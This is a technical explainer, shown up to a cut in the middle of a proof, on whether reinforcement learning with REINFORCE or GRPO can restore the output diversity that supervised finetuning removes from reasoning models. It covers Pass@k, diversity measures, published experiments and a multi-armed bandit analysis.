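# Whether reinforcement learning with REINFORCE or GRPO can recover diversity lost during supervised finetuning

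## The two training stages and what recovering diversity means

Diversity collapse occurs when training concentrates a language model's output on a few responses or a few ways of solving a problem. It is a particular concern for reasoning models, which developers usually train in two stages after pretraining. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate worked solutions token by token. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains it on its own attempts, rewarding those whose answers pass an automatic check. SFT often makes a single attempt more accurate but repeated attempts more alike. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) can restore the lost diversity. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) argued in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that it cannot, and gave a proof for a simplified setting that covers two standard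 RL algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO.

### A model as a distribution over responses

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a response, it draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

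In RL, such a distribution is called a policy. A problem's correct set is the set of responses that pass the check. The policy's total probability on that set, p, is the chance that one sampled response is correct.

The network's last step, the softmax, turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so no token ever has a probability of exactly zero. But *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct responses have probabilities so low that finite sampling practically never finds them. A solution with a probability of one in a million is missing from 9,999 of every 10,000 batches of 100 samples. Losing diversity therefore means pushing some solutions down to probabilities this low, and recovering it means raising those probabilities enough for sampling to find the solutions again.

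### What SFT and RL do to the distribution

SFT starts from a prompt x and a demonstrated solution y\*, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

loss = −log π(y\* | x).

The logarithm turns the product above into a sum with one term for each token of the demonstration. Each training step makes the demonstrated tokens more probable in their context. DeepSeek used 776,000 such examples to finetune *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model for mathematical problems.

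RLVR needs problems and a checker, but no demonstrations. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that kept the objective of RL from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. The checker compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs tests for code. The reward r is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic way to learn from such a reward. The model samples a response y, the checker returns r, and the weights θ move by

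θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(y | x),

where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. A correct response becomes more probable. A wrong one, with r = 0, leaves the weights where they were. Since probabilities add up to 1, whatever the correct response gains, other responses lose, and some of those may be correct too.

In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison, SFT and RL both follow the gradient of the log-probability of text. SFT multiplies this gradient by 1 and takes the text from a dataset, while RL multiplies it by a number that depends on the reward and takes the text from the model's own samples. SFT can therefore teach a solution that the model would never have written, but RL can directly reinforce only what the model already samples, so its results depend heavily on the policy at the end of SFT.

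Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the same paper, replaces the raw reward with a comparison. For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and response i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The advantage replaces r in the update, so responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, because a correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer others in the group are correct. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the reward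 contributes nothing to the update. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, and Dang and colleagues also omit this step in their proof. In either version, all correct responses in a group receive the same advantage, however common or unusual their method.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between a response's new and old probability. Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm used in some of the experiments on diversity. PPO gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward.

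Many RL runs add a KL penalty, which changes the quantity to maximise to

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all responses. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The penalty is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference; β sets its price. Practice varies widely. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its later reasoning model, where it also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. The Olmo 3 Think model, whose training Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced stage by stage, had no KL penalty at all.

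### Why SFT usually comes first

If a model never succeeds, RL has no correct responses to reinforce. When the chance of a correct response is 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain both correct and incorrect responses, compared with 81% when the chance is 0.1. Often the only purpose of an initial round of SFT is to make correct responses common enough for RL to learn from them. In a tool-use experiment in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without SFT for the task drove the reward towards zero, where it stayed. When GRPO started from an SFT checkpoint, the reward rose steadily, nearly to its maximum.

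The long SFT runs that narrow a model most may be longer than RL needs. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which the model builds a small database and looks facts up in it. RL from the base model failed, even with extra rewards for the right format. Early SFT checkpoints started RL with lower performance than late ones but ended at about the same level. This was a single task, and the comparison was of accuracy, not diversity.

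DeepSeek showed that SFT is not always necessary. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added a small round of SFT, on thousands of examples, before RL. Doing SFT first has remained common. DeepSeek did so for each of the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR with a variant of GRPO.

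### Pass@k

The most common test of whether a model's samples differ usefully is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single problem

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model solves each problem with probability p = 0.5 per attempt. Its Pass@1 is 0.5, and its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996. Another model has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Its Pass@1 and Pass@8 are both 0.5, because every attempt at a problem has the same result as the first. A model that always gives the same answer to a given problem has only these two values of p. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so for a given average accuracy, Pass@k is highest when p is the same on all problems and falls as p moves toward 1 on some problems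 and 0 on others.

Experimenters have to estimate p from a finite number of samples, and inserting the observed accuracy into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator, which is the fraction of size-k subsets of the n samples that contain at least one correct sample. With one correct sample in ten and k = 5, the first method gives 0.41 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.50.

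### Three things that recovery can mean

A claim that RL restores diversity may refer to the entropy of the whole policy, to Pass@k, or to how probability is spread over the correct set. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each possible outcome. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 bits for a single certain outcome and 3 bits for eight equally likely ones. The useful measure of spread over the correct set is each correct strategy's share, which is its probability divided by the total probability of the correct set.

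A toy problem shows how the three come apart. It has two correct strategies, A and B, and several possible wrong responses.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong responses | Entropy | Pass@2 | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 on one | 1.23 bits | 0.75 | 10% |
| More varied errors | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 over eight | 2.73 bits | 0.75 | 10% |
| Sharpened | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 on one | 0.55 bits | 0.99 | 1.1% |
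| Evened out | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 on one | 1.50 bits | 0.75 | 50% |

Spreading the errors over eight responses more than doubles the entropy but has no benefit. Sharpening, which raises the probability of outputs that were already likely, increases Pass@2 to 0.99 but nearly eliminates strategy B. The evened-out policy recovers B completely without changing Pass@2.

On a single problem, Pass@k depends only on p, not on how p is shared among the correct strategies. The same is true of the RLVR objective. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) observe in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy earns the maximum reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct response or spreads it equally over all of them. The shares matter if A stops working, say on a harder problem of the same type. If the probabilities stay the same, the sharpened policy then has p = 0.01 and a Pass@8 of 0.08,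 while the evened-out policy has p = 0.25 and a Pass@8 of 0.90. A narrow set of strategies can therefore go unnoticed on problems where the favoured one works but lower Pass@k on others.

### How experimenters measure diversity

Researchers regularly use several measures of diversity. Dang and colleagues used the first three below, sampling 100 responses per problem on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

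- Unique answers: the fraction of different final answers among the samples.
- Distinct sequences of operations: the fraction of different chains of arithmetic steps, such as 5 + 3 = 8 followed by 8 × 2 = 16.
- Embedding distance: how far apart the responses lie, on average, when a separate network turns each into a vector that represents its meaning. (Dang and colleagues report the reverse quantity, similarity.)
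- Token-level entropy: the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a response.
- Answer-level entropy: the entropy of the final answers, computed from their frequencies among the samples.

Different measures of diversity can give sharply different results. Wu and colleagues found some RLVR models with higher token-level entropy than their base models but lower answer-level entropy, meaning that each word was less predictable but the answers were less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3 with its Think version on a story-writing task. The Think version's stories were more varied in wording (a measure of this rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in content (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

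A decline in measured diversity is not always a loss, either. When a problem has one right answer, every additional unique answer is a mistake, so a perfect model has the lowest possible count of unique answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed embedding distance twice, over all samples and over only the correct ones. Only a measure restricted to correct responses is relevant to shares, and it must also detect differences in method, not just phrasing.

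### What depends on varied samples

Repeated sampling is the simplest case. When a checker is available at the time of use, such as tests for code, a user can draw k responses and keep one that passes, and Pass@k is then the success rate. Without a checker, a common substitute is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%. If a model is right 40% of the time, then given enough votes, the correct answer wins if the errors are scattered over many answers but loses if they all fall on one. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, RL improved majority voting but not Pass@k, which DeepSeek interpreted as a sign that RL had made correct answers more dependable without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

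Further RL also depends on variety. GRPO learns only from groups whose samples earn different rewards, and a strategy that is never sampled can't earn a reward, so RL may have little to select from if SFT has narrowed the policy too far. Whether RL can reverse the narrowing depends on which of the three meanings of recovering diversity is used. The proof by Dang and colleagues concerns how probability is divided among correct responses, while much of the experimental dispute is about Pass@k, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

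## How supervised finetuning narrows what a model samples

SFT narrows a model for two main reasons. The training data usually show only a few of the valid ways to solve each problem, and a large network trained on them for a long time becomes more confident than its accuracy warrants. How much SFT narrows a model depends on the data and the length of training. Some SFT runs add correct solutions that the original model rarely sampled.

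### Training on one solution per problem

The SFT loss is the cross-entropy, −log π(y\* | x). It reaches its minimum of zero only when the demonstrated solution has probability 1, so any probability on other solutions raises the loss, even if they are correct. At each token, the loss pushes the demonstrated token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a model starts solving a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.5 and by completing the square with probability 0.4. If the demonstration uses factoring, the upward push on factoring is 0.5 and the downward push on completing the square is 0.4, the largest for any alternative. *SED-SFT* (2026), which proposes a loss that protects diversity at selected tokens, says the model quickly converges along the single demonstrated path.

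Cross-entropy has no built-in preference for a single solution, however. If 60% of the demonstrations for a problem factor and 40% complete the square, the pushes cancel when the model's own probabilities are 60% and 40%. A dataset with one demonstration per problem can't convey such proportions for any one problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, analysed the effect of limited data using the collision probability C, which is the chance that two independent samples are the same. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities. Let d be the distribution that the demonstrations come from, π the finetuned model, and R = C(π) / C(d), so that R is above 1 when the model is narrower than its source. Averaged over many training runs on fresh data,

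average R = 1 + [variance of π + ‖b‖² + 2 d·b] / C(d),

where b is the average of π minus d, and the variance is summed over all outcomes. The first two terms in the brackets are never negative, but the third can have either sign, so SFT on limited data can leave a model either too narrow or too varied.

For the quadratic equation, suppose the two methods are equally common in d, so C(d) = 0.5, and the dataset contains one solution drawn at random. A model that fits this solution perfectly always uses the same method, so C(π) = 1 and R = 2. Averaged over many such datasets, the model uses the two methods equally often, so b = 0 and all of the excess comes from the variance.

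A real network uses the same weights for thousands of problems, so it can learn from the dataset as a whole that similar problems allow both methods. On further passes over the same data, it can then lower the loss by memorizing which method was paired with which problem. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the narrowing to two related causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the finetuning data, and it forgets what it knew before.

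### Why confidence keeps growing

Dang and colleagues used a linear classifier to show how confidence grows. Each data point has a label y of +1 or −1 and a vector x of 1,000 features, each normally distributed with mean y/√1000 and variance 1/2. The classifier has a weight vector w and outputs the label +1 with probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sampled label is therefore correct with probability p = σ(y w·x).

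Once w classifies every training point correctly, lengthening it raises the probability of every correct training label. This lowers the loss without changing any classification, so gradient descent lengthens w without limit, as Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. On new points, a longer w moves p towards 1 where the classifier is right and towards 0 where it is wrong.

Suppose that y w·x is +1 on 80% of the test points and −1 on the other 20%. Then p is 0.73 on the first group and 0.27 on the second, which gives a Pass@1 of 0.64 and a Pass@8 of 0.98. Making w five times as long moves p to 0.993 and 0.007, which raises Pass@1 to 0.80 but lowers Pass@8 to 0.81. Dang and colleagues observed this pattern on 400 test points. The values of p split towards 0 and 1, and Pass@k fell while Pass@1 kept improving.

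They consider a similar effect likely in large reasoning models, but the classifier is only an analogy. It can explain a fall in Pass@k, but not how one correct strategy displaces another, because each point has only one correct answer.

### Pass@k during long SFT runs

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same pattern several years earlier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. They finetuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. Accuracy with a single guess rose almost throughout, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attributed the drop to overconfidence from repeated exposure to the same data. Because they needed varied solutions to train a second model to judge whether a solution was correct, they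 finetuned the solution generator for only 2 epochs.

Dang and colleagues followed the process in more detail in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They finetuned them for 10 epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a collection of rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems with solutions, and sampled 100 responses per test problem. Pass@1 kept rising with longer SFT, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier. (They computed Pass@k directly from the observed accuracy, so their values are slightly too low.)

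On GSM8K, Gemma's responses also became more alike in their answers, sequences of operations and meaning. Most of the probability for each problem ended up on a single reasoning trace, not just a single answer. These measurements covered both correct and wrong responses, so part of the decline in diversity comes from wrong responses disappearing. But if nearly all samples for a problem follow one correct solution, any other correct strategy must be very rare.

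In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama-3-8B on the MATH dataset, either on final answers alone or on worked solutions, and found that the training format makes a large difference.

| Training examples | Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | – | 65.2% |
| Answers only | 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | – | 44.5% |
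| Worked solutions | 1 | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% | – |
| Worked solutions | 3 | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% | – |
| Worked solutions | 5 | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% | – |

Finetuning on answers only lowered Pass@256 by about 21 points in three epochs. When the training data included worked solutions, Pass@64 rose by 10 points and then fell by less than one, which is within measurement error. When a model writes out its reasoning, the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to it, and the model's confidence in its most likely answer grew much less in this format. In the answer-only runs, training on easy problems did the most harm. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest level of MATH problems was already lowering Pass@256 on the test set.

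Dang and colleagues also found a milder case when they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 5 epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The number of unique answers fell during training, but Pass@16 and Pass@32 never declined and only rose more slowly, while Pass@1 grew at a steady rate.

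### The spread of accuracy across problems

On a single problem, Pass@k rises whenever p rises. If the average Pass@k falls while the average Pass@1 rises, p must therefore have fallen on some problems. Dang and colleagues relate this to the spread of the error rate, 1 − p, over the test problems. If m is its mean and v its variance, then for k of at least 2

expected Pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2).

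The expected Pass@k is 1 minus the mean of (1 − p)^k. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of (1 − p)^k is at least (m² + v)^(k/2), where m and v are the mean and variance of the error 1 − p, and m² + v is the mean of (1 − p)². The expected Pass@k is therefore at most 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2), and a higher mean error or a higher variance lowers this upper bound.

The formula gives an upper bound, which is exact at k = 2. If p = 0.5 on every problem, the bound on Pass@8 is 0.996, which is also the true value. If p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, the bound falls only to 0.94, while the true Pass@8 falls to 0.50.

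A higher variance doesn't always mean a lower Pass@k, either. Consider two models with a Pass@1 of 0.5:

- The first has p = 0 on a tenth of the problems and p = 0.56 on the others. Its variance is 0.028 and its Pass@8 is 0.90.
- The second has p = 0.25 on half the problems and p = 0.75 on the other half. Its variance is 0.063, more than twice as high, but its Pass@8 is 0.95.

For large k, Pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have a per-sample success rate p close to 0. The best evidence from Dang and colleagues is therefore the full distribution of error rates on GSM8K. As SFT went on, the average error fell, but individual problems' error rates clustered near 0 and 1, as happens when a model settles on one answer per problem.

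### SFT that adds correct solutions

SFT can also widen what a model samples. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions that DeepSeek had finetuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and with RL-trained versions of both. They sampled 256 responses per problem, grouped similar texts into clusters, and counted the clusters of correct and of wrong responses. The average numbers of clusters per problem on AIME 2024 were as follows.

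| Model size | Clusters | Base | RL from base | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| 1.5B | wrong | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| 7B | correct | 7.3 | 3.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| 7B | wrong | 82.5 | 27.2 | 38.8 | 14.6 |
| 14B | correct | 7.5 | 1.9 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| 14B | wrong | 157.5 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 17.8 |

SFT multiplied the number of correct clusters by about five at every size. It also raised the 7B model's correct clusters on the HumanEval code benchmark from 23.6 to 48.9. But on AMC23, an easier competition, the 14B model's correct clusters fell from 32.8 to 24.1 after SFT. RL sharply reduced the number of wrong clusters and usually the number of correct ones as well.

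These counts overstate how much SFT spread probability over the correct set. A model that solves a problem 5 times in 256 attempts can have at most 5 correct clusters, so a more accurate model tends to have more clusters even if its correct responses are no more varied. The clustering also compares sequences of characters, so two wordings of one method can count as different clusters. Accuracy doesn't explain the reductions after RL, because RL normally makes more of the samples correct. Fewer clusters among more correct samples indicate a narrower policy.

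The DeepSeek models had trained on several solutions per problem, so Matsutani and colleagues also finetuned the 1.5B base model on s1K-1.1, which has only one. Correct clusters on AIME 2024 rose only from 4.4 to 6.9, while wrong clusters rose from 88.2 to 188.9. The comparison did not control for other differences between the two datasets, so the number of solutions may not be the reason for the smaller increase in correct clusters.

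Matsutani and colleagues compared a finished SFT model with the model before SFT, whereas Dang and colleagues compared late SFT checkpoints with earlier ones. Their findings are compatible because a model can learn new solutions from a stronger one early in SFT and then concentrate on a few of them as training continues.

### Solutions per problem, teachers and epochs

The most direct way to avoid narrowing is to train on several solutions per problem, but they have to differ in substance. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined 1,600 mathematics problems with at least 10 candidate solutions each. According to a language model acting as judge, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy for 58% of the problems. Ju and colleagues then finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 examples, chosen in different ways, and measured Pass@16 on the hardest problems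 in MATH500:

- 300 random problems with one solution each: 77.4%
- 100 random problems with three random solutions each: 77.2%
- 100 random problems with three solutions chosen to differ: 77.4%
- 100 problems chosen for having varied solutions, with three solutions chosen to differ: 79.3%

Adding more solutions per problem did not improve the score by itself. The score improved slightly, by about 2 points, when the problems had varied solutions. With five solutions for each of 60 problems, the score was 78.5%, because a fixed budget covers fewer problems when each has more solutions.

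The varied solutions don't have to come from a stronger model. Fithian and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had a model solve each programming problem several times, each time showing it all its earlier attempts and asking for a different solution. Finetuning for diversity this way raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, but slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy. The programs that passed the tests also became more varied in structure, which is better evidence than a rise in Pass@k alone that the model's set of correct solutions broadened.

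Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve the same tasks, to test the effect of more SFT data. They measured diversity with a version of R based on the similarity of programs. Before SFT, four models scored between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than the human programmers and others less. SFT moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below 1. With enough examples, SFT therefore brings a model's diversity towards that of its training data, which reduces diversity if the data are less varied than the model's original output.

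The choice of teachers, the models that write the SFT solutions, affects how narrow the data are. In the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues linked a larger loss of diversity during SFT to training on a narrow set of reasoning solutions. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared one teacher with twelve in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, using the same number of SFT examples. With twelve teachers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 18 points higher in Pass@64 on unseen puzzles. They measured this after RL, so the result combines the effects of both stages.

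Zhang and colleagues also compared models before RL, finetuning Olmo 3 7B on 100,000 solutions chosen to be either varied or similar in their sequence of reasoning steps. They then sampled eight responses to each of 64 mathematics problems. The model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy, but it produced both correct and wrong responses on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model. The difference is only five problems, but it would give GRPO more to learn from, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong responses.

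The number of epochs is the easiest factor to change. Cobbe and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems for up to 100 epochs, and Dang and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples for 10 epochs. Pass@k fell in both cases. It did not fall in the run with 114,000 examples and 5 epochs, although that run also used a larger model and longer solutions. Stopping SFT early preserves Pass@k but results in a lower Pass@1 than training longer. Dang and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint.

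## REINFORCE on a bandit with several correct answers

The argument that RL can't restore lost diversity is based on the multi-armed bandit, a simple RL problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends only on the arm. When several arms are equally good, REINFORCE on average favours the good arm that is already most likely, as long as the learner still makes mistakes. Dang and colleagues make the stronger claim that one good arm eventually ends up with all the probability. Their proof contains an error, and the claim is false in the limiting case where the learner makes no mistakes.

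### The bandit and its arms

The bandit has K good arms, which all give a reward of 1, and one bad arm, which gives 0. The policy stores one adjustable number θ per arm, its logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ).

Only the gaps between logits matter, because p₁/p₂ = exp(θ₁ − θ₂). Let q be the probability of the bad arm, so the policy's accuracy is 1 − q. At each step the learner samples one arm I and receives the reward r. REINFORCE then changes every logit:

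θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · r · (1[i = I] − pᵢ),

where 1[i = I] is 1 for the sampled arm and 0 for all others. After a failure, nothing changes. After a success, the sampled arm's logit rises by η(1 − p_I), and every other logit falls by η times that arm's probability. Suppose two good arms have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the bad arm has 0.5, and η = 0.1. If the learner samples the first good arm, its logit rises by 0.07, the bad arm's falls by 0.05 and the other good arm's falls by 0.02, although that arm did nothing wrong.

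Each arm represents a way of answering one prompt. Dang and colleagues describe the good arms as successful strategies, and Lochab and colleagues treat each arm as a cluster of solutions with the same underlying reasoning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a bandit analysis of GRPO with unreliable checkers, defines the probability of a reasoning mode as the total probability of the responses that belong to it. The single bad arm represents all wrong responses. The bandit model leaves out any links between strategies, such as shared steps or network weights.

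### The average update favours the leader

A good arm i gains when the learner samples it, which happens with probability pᵢ, and loses when the learner samples another good arm, which happens with probability 1 − q − pᵢ. The average change in its logit is therefore

η · [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − (1 − q − pᵢ)pᵢ] = η · pᵢ · q.

Every good arm's logit rises on average, but in proportion to the arm's own probability. The gap between two good arms changes on average by

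η · q · (p₁ − p₂),

which is positive whenever arm 1 is ahead. The pull towards the leader is strong when the policy makes many errors, fades as the errors disappear, and is exactly zero when q = 0. With no errors left, each arm's gains from its own samples cancel its losses from the samples of others.

The most likely good arm has an advantage only because the learner samples it more often; its reward is no higher than that of the other good arms. Dividing each reward by the arm's probability would remove this advantage. If two good arms are equally likely, the average update keeps them equally likely, but any difference in their probabilities grows.

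With more than two correct arms, arms other than the leader can also gain share. According to the equations in *Rate or Fate?*, an arm's share of the correct set grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, which is the collision probability within that set. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 38%, so only the first arm gains. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 34.5%, so the second arm also gains slightly for a while.

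*Rate or Fate?* states that its results hold for any reasonable grouping of responses into modes. This is true only if each mode has its own logit. Suppose instead that each response has its own logit. Strategy A has three wordings with a probability of 10% each, and strategy B has one wording with a probability of 20%. Strategy A is more likely overall, but REINFORCE favours B, because the update to each response's logit depends on the probability of that response.

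### How far the pull goes

Dang and colleagues don't calculate how unequal the good arms become by the time the errors are gone. For two good arms, the average update has an exact solution, which the following calculation derives. Let w be the leader's share, so that p₁ = (1 − q)w and p₂ = (1 − q)(1 − w). If the steps are very small, the policy follows the average update smoothly (researchers call this gradient flow). Since log[w/(1 − w)] = θ₁ − θ₂,

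rate of change of log[w/(1 − w)] = η · q(1 − q) · (2w − 1).

The bad arm's logit falls at the rate ηq(1 − q), while the good arms' logits, weighted by their shares, rise at the rate ηq(1 − q)[w² + (1 − w)²]. The odds of an error therefore follow

rate of change of log[q/(1 − q)] = −η · q(1 − q) · [1 + w² + (1 − w)²].

Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and η. Integrating the result gives a quantity that stays constant throughout training:

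[q/(1 − q)] · (2w − 1)³ / [w²(1 − w)²] = constant.

The flow equations in *Rate or Fate?* agree with this result. For two good arms and one bad arm, they reduce to the two rates above, apart from a common factor that changes only the speed.

Suppose training starts at q = 50% with the good arms split 60/40. The constant is then 1 × 0.008/0.0576 = 0.139. When q has fallen to 1%, the odds of an error are 0.0101, so the fraction containing w must equal 13.75, which gives w = 0.83. The table shows how the split changes from this start and from a 90/10 split. The last column also starts at 60/40, but with the errors divided equally among ten bad arms.

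| q | From 60/40 | From 90/10 | From 60/40, ten bad arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60/40 | 90/10 | 60/40 |
| 10% | 69/31 | 96.1/3.9 | 85/15 |
| 1% | 83/17 | 98.8/1.2 | 97.9/2.1 |
| 0.1% | 93/7 | 99.6/0.4 | 99.7/0.3 |

The average update thus makes an initial imbalance considerably worse, but the weaker arm keeps some probability as long as the error rate is above zero. With one bad arm, the weaker arm's share of the probability on correct arms eventually shrinks in proportion to √q, so cutting the error rate a hundredfold cuts the share tenfold. Much of the loss comes after accuracy is already high. From the 60/40 start, the weaker arm's share is 31% when accuracy reaches 90% and 7% when it reaches 99.9%.

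The weaker arm's probability can rise at first. From the 60/40 start, it grows from 20% to about 28% because both good arms gain probability from the bad one. It peaks when q is around 15% and has fallen to 17% by the time q reaches 1%. Early in training, a strategy can therefore appear more often among the samples while its share of the correct samples falls.

The last column matters because a language model can usually go wrong in many ways. For M equally likely bad arms, the conserved quantity becomes

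[q/(1 − q)] · (2w − 1)^(1 + 2/M) / [w(1 − w)]^(1 + 1/M).

On average, REINFORCE lowers each bad arm's logit in proportion to that arm's probability. Errors spread over many arms therefore disappear more slowly than errors on a single arm, which gives the policy more time to concentrate on the leading correct answer. Because Dang and colleagues model all errors as one bad arm, they understate the concentration that their mechanism would cause if each type of error had its own logit.

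### How sampling noise picks a leader

A real run samples arms at random, so it fluctuates around the average update. With η = 0.1, q = 50% and a 60/40 split, the gap between the two good logits changes by 0.005 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average change adds up faster than the noise, but it outweighs the noise only if enough steps remain before the errors disappear. A smaller η allows more steps, because the number needed to remove the errors is proportional to 1/η. Over those steps, the expected total change stays about the same while the total noise shrinks in proportion to √η.

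If the good arms start out equal, the initial push is zero and chance decides which one leads. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a closely related case. Two arms have almost the same average reward, differing by a small amount Δ, all other arms are worse by 1, and every arm starts with the same probability. He replaced the individual steps by a continuous random process, which he believes is a good approximation but has not proved to be one. While the bad arms are losing their probability, the gap between the two best logits is approximately normally distributed, with

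mean 2(e^(s/2) − 1)Δ and variance η(e^s − 1),

where s is a clock that advances as long as both the bad arms and the two best arms have appreciable probability. Random differences of about √η appear early, and the pull towards the leader then magnifies them exponentially. If √η is much larger than Δ, the policy "picks a winner" almost at random. By the time the bad arms are negligible, one of the two best arms has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one.

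Lattimore proved that this can keep the policy on the worse arm for the whole run if the number of arms grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the run's length. He believes the result fails when there are only three arms and one is clearly bad, and his simulations partly support this. That fits the calculation above, in which one bad arm produces a much weaker pull than ten.

Sampling noise continues after the pull has faded. With η = 0.1, q = 1% and a split of 83/17, the pull changes the gap by an average of only 0.0006 per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.075. The long-run outcome therefore depends mainly on the noise.

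### The collapse theorem and its proof

Dang and colleagues' Theorem C.1 states that under REINFORCE without a KL penalty, and with a small enough η, the probability of the most likely good arm tends to 1 with probability 1. (The theorem also covers GRPO, for which they give separate supporting lemmas.) "With probability 1" means that runs in which this fails are possible in principle but have a total probability of zero. The proof for REINFORCE has three steps:

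1. The bad arm's probability tends to zero. Its logit never rises and falls by ηq after each success. The sum of all logits stays constant, so if q stayed above some positive level, the bad logit would fall without limit and push q below that level.
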